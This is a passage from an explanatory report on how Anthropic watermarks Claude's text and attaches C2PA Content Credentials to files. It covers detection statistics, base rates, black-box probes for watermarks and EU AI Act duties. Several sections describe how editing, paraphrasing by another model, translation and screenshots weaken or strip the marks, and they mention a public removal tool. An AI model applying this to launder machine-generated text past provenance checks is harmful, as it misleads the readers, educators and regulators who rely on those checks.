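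Z = (S − Nμ₀) / (σ₀√N) and p = 1 − Φ(Z),

where Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below Z. Flagging texts with a p-value below 0.01 gives a false-positive rate of 1% by design. Sander and colleagues checked this on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each. For the basic tests they compared, the measured rates closely matched the intended ones down to about 1 in 10,000.

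A weighted mean makes better use of the same g-values by giving more weight to the early layers, which carry more of the watermark. For the choice between "overcast" and "grey", weights that decline steadily over 30 layers would increase the distance from chance by nearly a fifth, as much as adding about 40% more text would. The benefit may be smaller in practice, since He and colleagues said that the weighted mean performed much like the plain one, especially at high temperatures.

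Detectors can also give more weight to tokens where the model had more plausible options. This requires a language model to estimate the entropy at each position, but a small one is enough. In tests of TextSeal, weighting tokens this way with a 0.8-billion-parameter model improved the median p-value from about 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 1.6 million.

A Bayesian detector estimates the probability that a text is marked. Developers train it on examples of marked and unmarked text, so it learns which g-values are typical of each. Bayes' rule then gives

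P(marked | g) = P(g | marked) · π / [P(g | marked) · π + P(g | unmarked) · (1 − π)],

where g stands for the text's g-values and π is the share of texts assumed to be marked. Dathathri and colleagues found that a learned Bayesian score helped recover marks weakened by the fast version of speculative sampling. According to Hugging Face, the public release includes an example of how to train a detector.

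Sander and colleagues decided against the Bayesian detector for several reasons:

- It has no guaranteed false-positive rate.
- In their tests, it became much less accurate on kinds of text that were not in its training data.
- Its scores cannot be properly corrected when a detector tests many passages.
- Its decisions are hard to audit, which matters if a result has legal consequences.

Sander and colleagues also said that the detector was not open source and that they could not reproduce its published results. The first claim is hard to reconcile with the training example in the public release. They were promoting a rival watermark, but their concern about false positives is reasonable. A company can measure the false positive rate on a large sample of unmarked text, but that rate may not hold for very different text.

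He and colleagues tried eight tests that compare the whole spread of token scores with what chance would produce, instead of adding the scores up. The best of these tests did better than the usual sums, especially at low temperatures. Much of that advantage arose because the models in the study often got stuck repeating themselves. The researchers expect more powerful models to do this less often, which would make these tests less useful for Claude. They also warned against relying on these tests alone in legal proceedings, which may require an exact guarantee on false positives.

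### Measured detection rates

In their main test, Dathathri and colleagues had Gemma 7B answer questions from the ELI5 collection at a temperature of 0.7. They fixed the false-positive rate at 1% and plotted the share of watermarked answers the detector caught against the length of the text. They presented the results as curves, so later studies are more useful for exact figures.

He and colleagues tested a version of SynthID-Text on the open models OPT-1.3B, OPT-13B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their version had 30 layers but used g-values spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table shows the average share of marked texts detected at a 1% false-positive rate.

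| Task | Temperature | Tokens | Best score based on a sum | Best of the eight other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing web text | 0.3 | 200 | 41.2% | 63.6% |
| Continuing web text | 0.3 | 400 | 55.6% | 89.6% |
| Continuing web text | 0.7 | 200 | 97.2% | 97.7% |
| Continuing web text | 0.7 | 400 | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| Answering questions | 0.3 | 200 | 39.6% | 88.5% |
| Answering questions | 0.3 | 400 | 50.7% | 96.8% |
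| Answering questions | 0.7 | 200 | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Answering questions | 0.7 | 400 | 94.5% | 99.2% |

The last column slightly overstates how well detection works because it uses whichever test did best in each row, but the table still shows that temperature matters. With the sum-based scores, 200-token texts were more than twice as easy to detect at a temperature of 0.7 as at 0.3.

At 0.7, doubling the length barely improved the sum-based scores, although the illustrative case implies a larger gain. A likely reason is that texts differ in how much of the mark they carry. A few may be so predictable or repetitive that they carry almost none, so making them longer adds little evidence.

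When the mark was strong, a stricter threshold reduced detection only slightly. For 400-token continuations at a temperature of 0.7, He and colleagues lowered the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000. The share of marked texts caught by the best sum-based score fell from 97.8% to 95.8%.

Sander and colleagues tested SynthID-Text with 10 layers on step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, written by a newer model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. The p-value, averaged on a logarithmic scale, was about 1 in 250 trillion. Many word choices in such solutions are forced, but long reasoning probably contains enough open ones to make up for them.

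Watermarks are much harder to detect in short answers. In another experiment, Sander and colleagues used OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B to answer 6,000 questions in five languages at a temperature of 0.7. The answers averaged about 150 tokens, not counting the model's reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, they detected the TextSeal watermark in 63.3% of the marked responses. They found SynthID-Text harder to detect than TextSeal.

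None of these studies tested Claude. If Claude's word choices are more predictable than those of the models tested, a detector would need more text to reach the same level of confidence.

### When the detector gives no verdict

With a single threshold, a tiny difference in score can determine whether a detector flags a text. Dathathri and colleagues also tested a detector that abstains when the score is unclear. Among the texts it classified, they aimed to catch 95% of the marked ones and wrongly flag 1% of the unmarked ones.

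In the illustrative case, a detector could meet both targets for 200-token texts by giving no verdict on scores between about 1.4 and 2.4 standard deviations above chance. This would leave 19% of marked texts and 8% of unmarked texts without a verdict. At 50 tokens, the detector would have to withhold a verdict on about nine texts in ten.

Abstaining makes the verdicts more reliable, but it can make a detector look better than it is. A claim that the detector catches 95% of marked texts means little without the share of texts it declined to judge.

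### Why base rates matter

The share of flags that are correct depends on both the false-positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of tested texts that are actually marked. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore does not mean that 99% of flags are correct.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of marked texts and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If 100 of 1,000 texts are marked, it flags 95 of those and 9 of the other 900, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If only 10 are marked, it flags on average 9.5 of those and 9.9 of the other 990, so only about 49% of its flags are correct.

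The table shows that a lower false-positive rate helps a great deal. Its figures are for a detector that still catches 95% of marked texts, which is realistic only if the texts are long enough.

| Share of texts that are marked | Correct flags at a 1% false-positive rate | Correct flags at a 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 49% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 90% |

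For Claude's detector, the base rate is the share of texts that carry Claude's mark, which is lower than the share written with any AI model. The base rate also depends on why someone runs the test. It is probably higher for a fact-checker who tests one suspicious article than for a university that screens every essay.

Large-scale screening also produces many false positives, even at a low error rate. With a 1% false-positive rate, a university that tested 20,000 unmarked essays would wrongly flag about 200. A student who submitted 40 unmarked essays during a degree would have a 33% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once, if the errors are independent.

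The score is more informative than the flag alone. In the 200-token example, a text is flagged at the 1% level if it scores at least 2.33 standard deviations above chance. A score of 2.33 is about 11 times as likely for a marked text as for an unmarked one, while a score of 5 is about 44,000 times as likely.

According to Anthropic, someone with the key can "assign a probability that the text was generated by Claude". Converting a score to a probability requires assuming a base rate, which is the share of tested texts that Claude generated. Anthropic has not said which base rate it would use, or whether it leaves the conversion to the person running the test.

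### Anthropic's detector

In its August explainer, Anthropic said that it would "soon" offer a detection API, a service that other companies' software can query, but that it was still working out the details. On 20 November, Stellman (2026) wrote in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test text for the mark.

By early December, the detector was in private preview for the kinds of organisation named in the Code of Practice, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational organisations. Anthropic also gives access to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output to comply with the AI Act. Organisations can apply through an online form, and Anthropic plans to widen access. Anthropic also has a public checker for files, but *Check if a file was made with Claude* says this tool does not check text.

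Limiting access has a security benefit, because someone with unlimited use of a detector could keep rewording a text until it passed.

Anthropic has published very little about the detector's accuracy:

| Detail | What Anthropic has published |
|---|---|
| False-positive rate | Nothing |
| Share of marked texts that it catches | Nothing |
| Threshold for a positive result | Nothing |
| Minimum length | No number, only that very short passages may not give a reliable signal |
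| Scoring method | Nothing |
| Effect of length | Confidence increases as a passage gets longer |

Anthropic says in the help article that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive", mainly because Claude may only have edited or translated the text. The article doesn't mention the separate problem of false positives, in which a text written entirely without Claude happens to score high enough to be flagged. Organisations in the preview can't tell whether this happens once in 100 unmarked texts or once in a million unless Anthropic gives them the error rate.

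Researchers with access to a detector could measure some of this themselves. They could estimate its false-positive rate by submitting texts that people wrote before Claude existed. They would need a large sample, because even if the detector flagged none of 30,000 independent texts, they could be only 95% confident that the rate was below about 1 in 10,000. They could measure its detection rate by submitting new texts generated by Claude, at different lengths and on different subjects.

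### What outsiders can test without the key

Without the key or access to the detector, nobody can reliably test a single text for Claude's watermark, because the pattern looks like ordinary random variation. But outsiders may be able to find out whether a model uses a watermark by sending it many carefully chosen prompts.

*Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich, presents tests for whether a language model watermarks its text. The tests need only the model's replies, not its probabilities or settings. They cover three families of watermark and worked on a range of schemes in experiments with five open models. Long before Anthropic announced its watermark, the team also ran the tests on GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, and showed that they were practical and cheap to run on commercial models.

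The researchers test for green-list watermarks by asking the model to complete a sentence with a random word from a list of four fruits. The sentence starts with a phrase such as "I bought" and ends with a repeated digit. They vary both the verb and the digit, and ask for many completions of each combination. A green list depends only on the last few tokens, so the fruit the model favours can change with the digit but should stay much the same when the verb changes. To check whether the pattern could be due to chance, they shuffle the results many times and count how often an equally strong pattern appears.

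A different test looks for watermarks that take their random numbers from a long fixed list and start each response at a random place in it. This resembles the Monopoly game that uses the digits of pi. A list with k starting places allows at most k different answers to the same prompt. After n requests, the expected number of different answers is

k · (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ).

Gloaguen and colleagues used the prompt "This is the story of". An unmarked model should give a different answer to it almost every time, but a watermarked model with 256 starting places would give only about 251 different answers to 1,000 requests.

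The researchers' remaining test is for watermarks that keep a record of which groups of tokens they have used and switch off when a group recurs. They ask the model to choose between two fruits and check whether the odds change once the watermark has used the preceding tokens.

These tests did not target SynthID-Text, but some of the same ideas should apply to it. A tournament with a fixed key and 30 layers strongly favours one option after a particular group of tokens, so the fruit test might reveal the watermark. The memory test might also show whether Anthropic applies repeated context masking across several responses.

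Outsiders could also look for evidence against Anthropic's claim that the watermark does not identify users by sending the same prompt many times from two accounts with identical settings. If each account had its own key, answers from the same account should be more alike than answers from different accounts, whereas a shared key should produce no such difference. Finding no difference would count against separate keys, but would not rule out every other way of hiding information in the text.

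## In which texts is the watermark weak or missing?

The watermark is weak wherever Claude had little choice of wording. Short passages contain few choices, and in exact facts, calculations, code and proofreading, most words have no good alternative. Light editing afterwards also weakens the watermark, and a full rewrite or a translation by someone else can remove it. Anthropic warns that six older models may not carry the watermark reliably when users change the sampling settings.

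### Short passages and firm facts

Anthropic says that detection "doesn't work well on small samples". In a headline of 20 tokens, for example, a detector can score only the last 16 if the seed depends on the four preceding tokens. Even if all 16 were as open as the choice between "overcast" and "grey", the headline would score about 1.75 standard deviations above chance on average, and one unmarked headline in 25 would score at least that high.

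The total length of the text tested matters, so fifty short product reviews from one account might give a confident result if the detector pooled their scores.

Predictable wording costs even more than shortness. In the earlier illustrative case, a 200-token text in which half the choices were open scored 3.1 standard deviations above chance. Halving the share of open choices quadruples the length needed for the same score:

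| Share of open choices | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 200 |
| 25% | 800 |
| 10% | 5,000 |
| 5% | 20,000 |

When a fact allows only one correct word, the watermark has "nothing to act on". Anthropic's example is a sentence about Isaac Newton that breaks off after "Principia…", where only "Mathematica" is right. A factual passage still contains some choices, since Claude could call the book Newton's "most famous" or "best-known" work. The watermark also depends on how certain the model is of the next word, so an obscure date it has learned imperfectly can carry more of the watermark than a famous one.

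### Does Anthropic switch the mark off?

Anthropic's other example is "2 + 2 =", where it says the watermark "isn't applied". This could mean that the tournament has almost no effect there, as in the published method, or that Claude's software has a separate rule that switches the watermark off. A user could not tell the difference.

*Linguistics-Aware Non-Distortionary LLM Watermarking* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of the tournament that uses fewer layers where grammar leaves less choice. After "a quiet", for example, the next word is almost always a noun. The software used between 5 and 30 layers per position. In tests on six languages, a marked text outscored an unmarked one 99.6% of the time, compared with 99.7% for SynthID-Text with about 28 layers throughout. The paper also proves that each word keeps its average probability if the software fixes the number of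 layers before it draws the word. Anthropic could therefore use a similar rule without contradicting its claims about quality.

Park and colleagues can work out the number of layers from the text alone, but a rule based on the model's own probabilities is harder to reconstruct during detection. The detector would have to either run a language model to find the positions where the watermark was off or include those positions, which would add noise to the score.

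Nemecek and colleagues argue that any provider has good reason to use a cutoff for predictable text. They point out that no provider discloses whether it uses one, what the threshold is, or how much of its output is affected. So someone who tests a page of figures and finds no watermark cannot tell whether the mark was too faint to detect or Anthropic had turned it off.

### Code and its comments

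Code is short, and its wording is predictable. A programmer can choose a variable's name freely the first time but must repeat it exactly afterwards, and the rules of the programming language determine much of the rest. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of the watermark than other text. Comments, the notes that programmers leave for human readers, have the freest wording.

Nemecek and colleagues tested the watermark on code by having two open models, Gemma and Llama, solve 364 programming problems ten times each. The detector scored a watermarked solution higher than an unwatermarked one only 55% of the time for Gemma and 57% for Llama, where chance would give 50%. The figures for prose were 78% and 82%. Between 25% and 31% of the code samples were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, so no detector could tell those versions apart.

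The solutions were also short, with fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's reaching 200 tokens. Claude Code can write programs of many thousands of tokens, which might contain enough arbitrary choices for detection, but this experiment did not test programs that long.

Anthropic says that the watermark will "by definition" have a negligible effect on the code itself. For Gemma, 61.8% of watermarked solutions passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of unwatermarked ones. For Llama, the pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7%, a drop unlikely to be due to chance alone. Nemecek and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a watermark that changed the model's probabilities made code less correct, and limiting the watermark to high-entropy tokens largely solved the problem. Llama's small loss with one set of keys doesn't show that Claude's code suffers, but it does show that the effect has to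 be measured and can't be assumed negligible by definition.

The European Commission's guidelines exclude source code from the EU's marking duty, so Nemecek and colleagues seem too strict in treating the weak mark in code as a possible failure to meet that duty. The law firm William Fry thinks the exclusion probably extends to comments inside the code, but not to separate documentation or explanations that the same system writes. If Claude adds three paragraphs explaining a program, they count as ordinary text, and a detector is most likely to find a mark there.

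### The dispute over proofreading

The AI Act's exemption for standard editing covers spelling and grammar correction. On 13 August, Stan (2026) objected in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* that Claude would mark such text anyway, because a watermark at the model level "cannot distinguish a full draft from a comma".

Stan wrote before Anthropic had explained its method and relied on the help article, which names proofreading as a task whose output can carry a mark. Anthropic's explainer of 14 August says light proofreading may leave too little of the watermark to detect, since nearly all the words are the writer's.

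The published method suggests that the watermark is weak in text Claude has only corrected. Claude generates every word of the corrected text, including those it leaves unchanged, and the software runs the tournament each time. But if the instruction is to fix only errors, the model is almost certain that the next word should be the writer's own, so the tournament has few real alternatives to choose from. A copied word is then as predictable as "Mathematica" after "Principia", and so are many corrections, such as "their" for a mistaken "there".

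The table below estimates the effect for a 1,000-token text. It assumes that half of the words Claude chose were open choices, as in the earlier example, and that the detector has a 1% false-positive rate.

| Share of words that Claude chose | Standard deviations above chance | Probability of a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1% |
| 2% | 0.1 | 1.4% |
| 10% | 0.7 | 5% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 17% |
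| 40% | 2.8 | 67% |
| All | 6.9 | Over 99.9% |

If Claude corrects 2% of the words in a text, a detector is hardly more likely to flag it than a text written without Claude, so Anthropic is probably right about a grammar check of an email or an essay. The risk rises with length, as Anthropic acknowledges. On the same assumptions, a detector that tested a proofread book of 130,000 tokens as a whole would flag it about 23% of the time.

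Stan is right that the software makes no exception for exempt work. "Proofreading" is also a loose term. If someone asks Claude to tidy up a paragraph, it may change a third of the words, and the writer may still consider the result entirely their own. Anthropic has published no measurements of how often its detector flags human text that Claude has edited, and Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed text with any watermark.

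The legal part of the objection is weaker, because the exemption doesn't give writers a right to unmarked text.

After Anthropic's reply, Holland & Hart's *Claude Leaves a Mark*, a note for lawyers, still warned that a brief written by a lawyer and sent to Claude "solely for grammar, style, translation, or proofreading" may carry the same type of signature as one that Claude drafted. The type is the same, but the strength could differ greatly between those four tasks. A grammar check may leave almost no signature, while a change of style can replace much of the wording.

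### Heavy editing, summaries and translations by Claude

Heavy editing by Claude can leave a strong watermark even if every idea is the user's. The watermark depends on who chose the words, so a memo that Claude writes from a manager's rough notes will carry nearly as much of it as a memo that Claude writes from scratch.

In a summary, Claude also has to keep the names, figures and technical terms of the original, but it decides what to include and how to connect it. The main obstacle to detection is that a summary may be short, perhaps only 100 words for a 20-page report.

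Claude's translations also carry the watermark. The source text fixes the meaning, so Claude probably has less freedom to choose words than in an original essay, but most sentences have several good translations.

Translation is a better example for the critics than proofreading. In its description of the Commission's draft guidelines, the law firm Covington grouped AI translations and summaries with substantial changes, which providers would have to mark. According to Stephenson Harwood, the final version exempts translations. An author who has Claude translate their Portuguese novel into English will get a strongly marked text even though the marking duty does not cover translation.

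### What later editing does

Copying a passage leaves the watermark intact, but changing a word removes the evidence at that position and alters the seeds for the next few tokens. When each seed is based on the previous four tokens, the evidence at a position survives only if that token and the four before it are unchanged. If an editor changes 10% of the tokens at random, the evidence survives at about 59% of positions (0.9⁵).

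Such editing matters more for short texts. In the illustrative case, at a false-positive rate of 1%, it would reduce the detection rate for a 200-token text from 78% to 31%, while the rate for an 800-token text would still be about 91%. Real edits tend to cluster in particular sentences, which leaves more of the watermark intact in the rest of the text. This fits Anthropic's statement that light editing "probably won't remove the watermark completely".

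Adding unmarked text to a marked passage lowers the document's overall score but leaves the passage's mark intact. On 11 August, before Anthropic had explained its method, Daring Fireball's *Anthropic Posts ‘How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content’ Without Explaining How Claude Marks* (2026) asked whether quoting a marked passage would make a person's own prose look AI-generated. Quoting 50 marked tokens in a 1,000-token essay would raise the essay's score by only about a third of a standard deviation. A detector that searches for marked stretches within a document could still flag a long quotation.

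Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged in the original SynthID-Text paper that edits, including paraphrasing by another language model, weaken the watermark, though they noted that paraphrasing usually changes the text significantly. In *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google’s SynthID*, Han, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this weakening on 200 watermarked texts and 200 human-written texts. Each watermarked text was 200 tokens long and came from a small model with 1.3 billion parameters.

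| Change to the marked text | Marked texts caught | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% |
| Synonyms for up to 30% of words | 98% | 0.5% |
| Synonyms for up to 50% of words | 91% | 3.5% |
| Synonyms for up to 70% of words | 82% | 3.5% |
| Placed in human text five times as long | 98.5% | 27% |
| Placed in human text ten times as long | 99.5% | 53% |
| Paraphrased by a language model, three settings | 90–92% | 13–23% |
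| Translated into another language and back, four languages | 68–76% | 3–23% |

The two columns are meaningful only together, because Han and colleagues chose a new threshold for each row that best balanced the two. A detector that catches 99.5% of marked texts but also flags 53% of unmarked ones is nearly useless. At a fixed false-positive rate of 1%, the detector would have caught far fewer of the diluted and paraphrased texts.

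The detector still caught a surprisingly high 82% of the texts after synonym replacement. If the software had changed 70% of the words at random, only about 0.2% of positions would have kept their evidence of the watermark. Many words probably stayed the same, because the software stopped when it ran out of suitable synonyms and its method of choosing a replacement could put the original word back.

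These texts also had an unusually strong mark before any changes, and Han and colleagues' detector separated them perfectly from human writing. Nemecek and colleagues tested unedited prose of the same length from their two larger models and caught only 39% of it at a 1% false-positive rate. At 400 tokens, they caught 56% to 59%. If Claude's wording is similarly predictable to that of those models, editing would push many short texts below the detection threshold sooner than Han and colleagues' figures suggest.

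### Full rewrites and translations by someone else

Anthropic says that replacing every word will remove the watermark, and that one could then question whether the text is still AI-generated. This point is fair if a person takes Claude's ideas and writes a new text, but less convincing if another AI model does the rewriting, because the unmarked result is still AI-generated.

Translation by another system also weakens or removes the watermark, since it replaces every word. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* cites Google's warning that translation can greatly reduce confidence in a SynthID-Text result. It also cites a 2024 study of three other watermarks, in which detection after translation sometimes fell close to random guessing. Translating a text back into its original language restores some of the original phrases, which may be why Han and colleagues could still detect part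 of the watermark after doing so.

No watermark of this kind can fully prevent such losses. Nemecek and colleagues cite a theoretical result that anyone who can judge a text's quality and generate rewrites can remove any watermark that preserves quality, but this doesn't show that any particular removal tool works. They also report that one tool received more than 10,000 endorsements on the software platform GitHub within a week of Anthropic's announcement, although nobody had published evidence that it worked.

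### Older models and sampling settings

Text that a Claude model wrote before Anthropic added marking to that model has no watermark, and Anthropic cannot add one to copies already in circulation. Anthropic also warns that, even with marking in place, text from six older models may not reliably carry the mark if temperature, top_p or top_k differs from its default.

Low entropy is one reason the watermark can be weak, and lowering the temperature reduces entropy. For the four weather words, the expected g-value in the first layer of the tournament is 0.66 at a temperature of 1, 0.62 at 0.5 and only 0.503 at 0.1. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most likely word, so the key has no influence. Developers often choose a low temperature to get consistent answers, so text from their products may carry a very faint mark.

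Low entropy cannot explain why the warning also covers higher temperatures, since the expected g-value in the same example rises to 0.68 at a temperature of 2. The limit therefore appears to come from Anthropic's own implementation. Requests with custom settings may go through a part of the software where the watermark does not work properly, but Anthropic has not explained the problem.

The warning may omit newer models simply because their users can't change the three settings from their defaults. According to OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, none of the three settings affects Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* reports the same change for Sonnet 5. If other recent models work the same way, the lack of a warning doesn't show that Anthropic has fixed the underlying problem.

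## How are images and other files from Claude marked?

Image files from Claude carry a Content Credential, a signed note in the file's metadata. Anthropic has not described any watermark in the picture itself. Software can check a Content Credential exactly, whereas a detector for the text watermark can only give a probability. But taking a screenshot is enough to lose the credential, while removing the text watermark takes heavy editing.

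Some early coverage blurred this difference. The headline of SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to start watermarking Claude-generated text, images* (2026) suggests a watermark for both text and images. Three days later, Anthropic wrote that the note is "very different from a watermark" and that "nothing in the file changes". The picture does stay the same, but the file grows slightly because the software stores the note inside it.

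### How Claude makes image files

Claude doesn't create photos or illustrations the way image generators do, according to Anthropic's *Can Claude produce images?*. *Claude Opus 5*, for example, accepts text and images but produces only text, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes. Users can still get pictures from Claude in several ways:

- **Drawing in code.** Claude can write a diagram or chart as SVG, a format in which text describes shapes, such as a blue circle of a given size at a given point. A browser turns the description into a picture.
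- **Running a program.** Claude can write a short program that draws a chart and saves it as PNG. Anthropic's *Generated Files* describes files of this kind as ones that Claude created "via tool use".
- **Processing an upload.** A user can give Claude a picture and ask for a smaller version or a different format.
- **Calling another company's model.** Add-ons can connect Claude to outside image generators. CreativeClaw's *Image Generation in Claude* advertises one that offers several. Another company's model then makes the picture, and it is unclear whether Anthropic adds a credential of its own.

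An SVG file is both a picture and text that Claude wrote token by token. Anthropic says its watermark applies to all text that supported models generate, so SVG code should carry it too, though probably as faintly as other code. If someone converts the drawing to a PNG, the code disappears, and the only text left is any words visible in the picture.

### Which file types carry a credential

Anthropic gives PNG, JPEG and SVG as examples of supported types, but neither the help article nor the August explainer has a full list. Anthropic's *Check if content is made with Claude* lists many more types that its file checker accepts, including GIF, WEBP, TIFF, HEIC and AVIF images and MP4 and MOV videos. These may include types that Claude doesn't mark.

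Marking matters more as Claude produces more kinds of file. *Build live dashboards and animate explainers with Claude* (2026) announced that Anthropic had extended its tools for documents, slides and designs to every plan in October and released a test version of an animation tool. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, text in PDFs, Word documents and HTML files needs both layers of marking. Content Credentials can be added to PDFs and common Office files. Anthropic's two articles do not mention credentials for documents, although the text of a document Claude writes should carry the watermark.

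### How a Content Credential works

The standard behind Content Credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body whose standard camera makers and photo-editing software also use. C2PA (2025) describes a credential as a set of statements, a claim that ties them together, and a signature. Software creates one as follows:

1. It writes down statements about the file, called assertions. At least one must record what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". Others can name the tool or disclose the use of AI.
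2. It puts the file's contents through a hash function and adds the resulting number to the statements. C2PA calls this a hard binding and requires it in every credential.
3. It gathers the statements into the claim and signs it with a private key that only the signer has.
4. It attaches a certificate, in which an outside organisation confirms who owns the matching public key. Secure websites use certificates of the same type.

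The software then stores the whole package in the file. Suppose F is the file's contents apart from the credential, H is the hash function and C is the claim. The credential contains

h = H(F) and s = Sign(private key, C),

where C covers h and the other statements. To check the file, a reader's software recomputes H(F) and compares it with h, then confirms that

Verify(public key, C, s) = true.

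With a typical 256-bit hash, the chance that an altered file happens to produce the same value is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Copying a Claude credential onto a different picture therefore causes a mismatch, and changing a statement in the credential invalidates the signature.

Finally, the software checks whether the certificate traces back to an organisation on C2PA's trust list. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) calls a credential "valid" if it is intact, even if its signer is not on the list, and "trusted" if its signer is also on the list. Without this check, anyone could make a certificate in Anthropic's name and sign a false note with it.

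Certificates expire, so an old credential can become invalid even if nobody has changed the file. C2PA addresses this with a trusted timestamp, which proves that the file and its credential existed while the certificate was still valid.

A signature also needs two keys, while the text watermark needs one. Anyone who has the watermark key can detect the pattern and produce text that contains it, so Anthropic has to keep the key secret. With a Content Credential, Anthropic can give everyone the public key for checking signatures without letting anyone else sign, which is why the file checker can be open to the public.

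### What happens to one PNG

Suppose Claude draws a bar chart of a shop's monthly sales, and Anthropic's software saves it as a PNG with a credential. The table shows what a full C2PA check would find after different kinds of handling.

| What someone does with the chart | What happens to the credential | Result of a full check |
|---|---|---|
| Copies or renames the file | It stays in the file, and the hash still matches | Intact credential from Anthropic |
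| Recolours a bar in software that keeps the metadata but does not support C2PA | It stays in the file, but the hash no longer matches | Credential fails the check |
| Recolours a bar in software that discards the metadata | It disappears | No credential |
| Recolours a bar in software that supports C2PA | The software adds a new credential that refers to the old one | Intact credential from the new signer, with the chart's history |
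| Re-saves the chart as a JPEG in ordinary software | It usually disappears | No credential |
| Takes a screenshot | The new file never had it | No credential |

A screenshot loses the credential because the computer copies only the visible pixels into a new file. Converting the PNG to a JPEG invalidates the credential even if the software copies it across, because the JPEG's contents differ from the PNG's and the hash no longer matches. Only software that signs a new credential can preserve the history.

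A failed check shows that something changed, but not how much. Changing one pixel and redrawing every bar produce the same mismatch.

People often lose credentials by accident because some websites and messaging services shrink or convert uploaded pictures. C2PA therefore advises people to work from the original exported file and to edit it only in software that supports the standard.

### What Claude's credential records

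The credential is a short note that Claude made or processed the file. Anthropic's August explainer states this as fact, while Anthropic's checker page says Claude "may have" done so. Under either wording, the note covers both a diagram Claude designed from scratch and a holiday photo it only converted from PNG to JPEG.

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non Synthetic Content* (2026) describes separate statements for the actions performed on a file and for the use of AI, and a way to mark which parts of a picture AI changed. The European Commission's Code requires signed metadata to record whether content is AI-generated or manipulated, and encourages companies to add the name of the AI system, the company, the time and the type of edit, such as removing an object. Anthropic's short description doesn't show how many of these details Claude's credentials contain,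 but anyone with a marked file can check in a general C2PA viewer.

Anthropic says the credential does not identify the user or the author of the underlying content. This is a choice, since the C2PA standard allows a credential to hold much more information. It can list the materials used to make a file, which C2PA calls ingredients, including the prompt given to an AI system. A prompt stored in the metadata of a chart of unpublished sales figures could reveal more than the chart does.

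### Anthropic's file checker

Anyone can test a file for a Claude credential with Anthropic's free checker. The tool runs in the user's browser, so the file never leaves the device. It looks only for credentials that point to Claude and does not check text.

Anthropic also says that the checker "only reads the attached credential, not the file itself". This probably means that the tool doesn't analyse what the picture shows. But taken literally, it would mean that the tool skips the hash comparison, which requires reading the file's contents, and so would accept a Claude credential that someone had moved to another picture. A user who needs to rule this out can check the file with another C2PA tool. C2PA recommends a free public site that reports whether a credential is valid and trusted, who signed it and when. The site also reads credentials from other companies.

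### Why a platform may mark text but not files

Claude's text carries the watermark on Google Cloud, but Anthropic's list of platforms that attach credentials to files doesn't include Google Cloud. This is because software signs a file when it saves the finished version, and a cloud service without Claude's file-creation features doesn't save finished files.

A developer might use Claude through Google Cloud to write a program that draws a sales chart. The code may contain a faint text watermark, but when the developer runs the program on their own server, the resulting PNG has no mark from Anthropic. If the developer asks for the same chart in the Claude app, Anthropic's software creates the file and can sign it.

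A user who copies Claude's program from the app and runs it on a laptop will also get an unsigned chart, even if the platform supports credentials. Signing the chart on the laptop would require a private key there, and the user could extract the key and sign anything in Anthropic's name. The European Commission's Code recognises that software running locally may not be able to keep a key secure. The program could instead send the file's hash to Anthropic's servers for signing, but the help article does not describe such a service.

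To meet its own duties under the AI Act, a company that builds a charting product this way may have to add credentials itself or use a platform that adds them.

### What the Code requires for images

For images, the Code normally requires both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the metadata requirement, although the Code doesn't name it. Anthropic's credentials therefore fit that requirement. As of 3 December, Anthropic's help article described only watermarks in text and credentials on files, not watermarks in images.

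The European Commission's Code calls for two layers of marking because its drafters concluded that no single technique yet meets all four legal requirements. Together, the marks should withstand ordinary processing as far as technically feasible, including screenshots, changes of file format, cropping, and printing and scanning. Most of these operations defeat embedded metadata, either by discarding the credential or by breaking its link to the file.

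The Code's exception for free-form text does not cover image files. Another exception lets systems built into physical products use only one layer if their output cannot leave a closed environment that is "mainly instructive in nature". Claude's users can download their pictures and post them anywhere, so this exception does not apply. The remaining option is to prove to the authorities that a single technique performs just as well, but metadata alone would have trouble passing a test that includes screenshots. Anthropic may have documented such tests for regulators without publishing them.

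Anthropic could also argue that much of Claude's image output falls outside the marking duty. The exemption for standard editing covers format conversion and minor cropping, which are typical of Claude's edits to uploaded pictures. The exclusion of source code might extend to an SVG drawing, which is both code and a picture. Anthropic could also argue that marking some images is not technically feasible, because an SVG has no pixels to alter and a bar chart with a few flat colours has less room for a hidden signal than a photograph. These arguments would not obviously cover a detailed illustration that Claude drew in code and exported as a PNG.

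Anthropic makes none of these arguments in the help article or the explainer. In August, the compliance firm Kaamel wrote that Anthropic had not fully explained whether files would also get a watermark, and had not published tests showing that metadata alone works as well. The two articles still leave both points open, so outsiders cannot tell from them how Anthropic meets the two-layer rule. Anthropic may still be complying with the Code, since it may have an undisclosed watermark, private test results or a narrower reading of the duty.

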